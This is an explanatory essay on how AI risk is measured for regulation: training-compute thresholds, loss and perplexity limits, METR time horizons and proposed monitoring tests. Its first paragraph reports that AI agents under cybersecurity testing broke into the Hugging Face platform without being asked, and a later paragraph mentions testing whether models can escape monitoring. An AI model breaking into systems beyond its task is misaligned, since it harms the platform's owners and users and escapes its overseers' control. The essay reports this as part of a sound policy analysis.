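Tests have to connect a model's abilities with danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. A tester might have some novices attempt a simulated series of steps with the model's help and others without it, then compare how often each group succeeds. The result is better evidence of danger than compute or loss. But this comparison measures how much a model helps a person who wants to do harm, not what the model might do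 on its own. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone having asked them to.

Legislators used a simpler rule, the total number of operations in training:

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | Developers must report to the government |
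| European Union's AI Act of 2024 | 10^25 | Regulators presume that the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Developers have safety and reporting duties |

For comparison, 10^26 operations is about 320 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticised these thresholds in her 2024 paper "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform older, larger ones, and developers can improve a model after pretraining or run it with more compute for each answer. She also thought governments had overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale, and had done little to justify the numbers they chose. She recommended thresholds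 that change over time and a wider set of risk measures.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds that year as a first filter. Compute is easy to count, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can partly verify it. Regulators can use it to pick out the few models that deserve closer study, then use other tests to decide what to do about them. This is a good reply to the objection that compute doesn't measure danger, since a first filter doesn't have to, but a weaker one to Hooker's point about change, because a filter is no use if it misses the most capable models.

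### Kaplan and McCandlish on the limits of loss and compute

By December 2026, some of those models were falling below the thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

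He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) had published the company's loss figures and suggested that developers use perplexity in shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Nearly seven years after the scaling paper, he could forecast the loss but not what would come with it. He expected further "transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70, and added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

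A shared limit also requires companies to measure loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict the same sentence equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 14, their losses per token are 2.0 and about 1.4. Regulators could correct for this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, raised the harder problem that a developer could deliberately make a model's perplexity worse with little effect on the abilities the developer cared about.

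Kaplan accepted that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and called it "an excellent research tool". He doubted that a limit on loss would work alone, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In Lorica's summary of the argument, developers who reached the limit would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own safety problems, and could use the wait to invent better training methods.

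According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish also said that day that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

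Recommending regulation that would cover more of one's own models is fairly good evidence of sincerity. The disclosure also advertised Anthropic's efficiency soon after the company had sold shares to the public, although McCandlish said that revealing the figure put it at a competitive disadvantage.

This weakens plans for controlling AI by monitoring large computers, though it doesn't refute the 2020 results, which held for a fixed method. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that proposed international agreements assumed nobody could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more. He guessed that methods new in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient. If he is right, a developer could now use 10^26 operations to match a model that had needed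 3 × 10^26, and monitors would have to watch clusters a third the size.

### Measuring abilities directly

Many people who want a warning now look at what finished models can do and extend that trend instead. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. They modelled a system's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t as

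P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. If β were 1, a system with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person about seven hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Coincidentally, OpenAI had found in 2018 that training compute was growing at almost the same rate. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

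The trend has given useful but imprecise forecasts. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this prediction much too conservative, because a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66. The November figure is close to her original prediction, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the two are only loosely comparable.

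The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

It is less clear how well the tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot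 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What is left of compute as a warning

Training compute is still the only one of these measures that a regulator can know before a model exists. Regulators can use it to identify which developers deserve attention, especially with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a sudden order for far more chips would still be a reason to ask questions. But a low figure is no longer very reassuring. The compute a company has for experiments may now be a better warning than the compute it uses for one training run, because experiments produce new methods.

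Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes to test what finished models can do and whether they can escape monitoring, and to measure how much AI contributes to developing its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. METR has already attempted part of this at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the increase.

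These tests measure danger more directly than loss does, but they give less warning because a company must train at least part of a model before anyone can test it. They also depend on the company's cooperation. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, he said that companies rarely share this kind of data.

The compute thresholds and testing policies of 2023 show that some people did respond to the link between scale and risk, but more than three years after the scaling paper, when GPT-4 was already on sale. ChatGPT's popularity probably did more to prompt them than any scaling curve. Pachocki's limits are still only a proposal.
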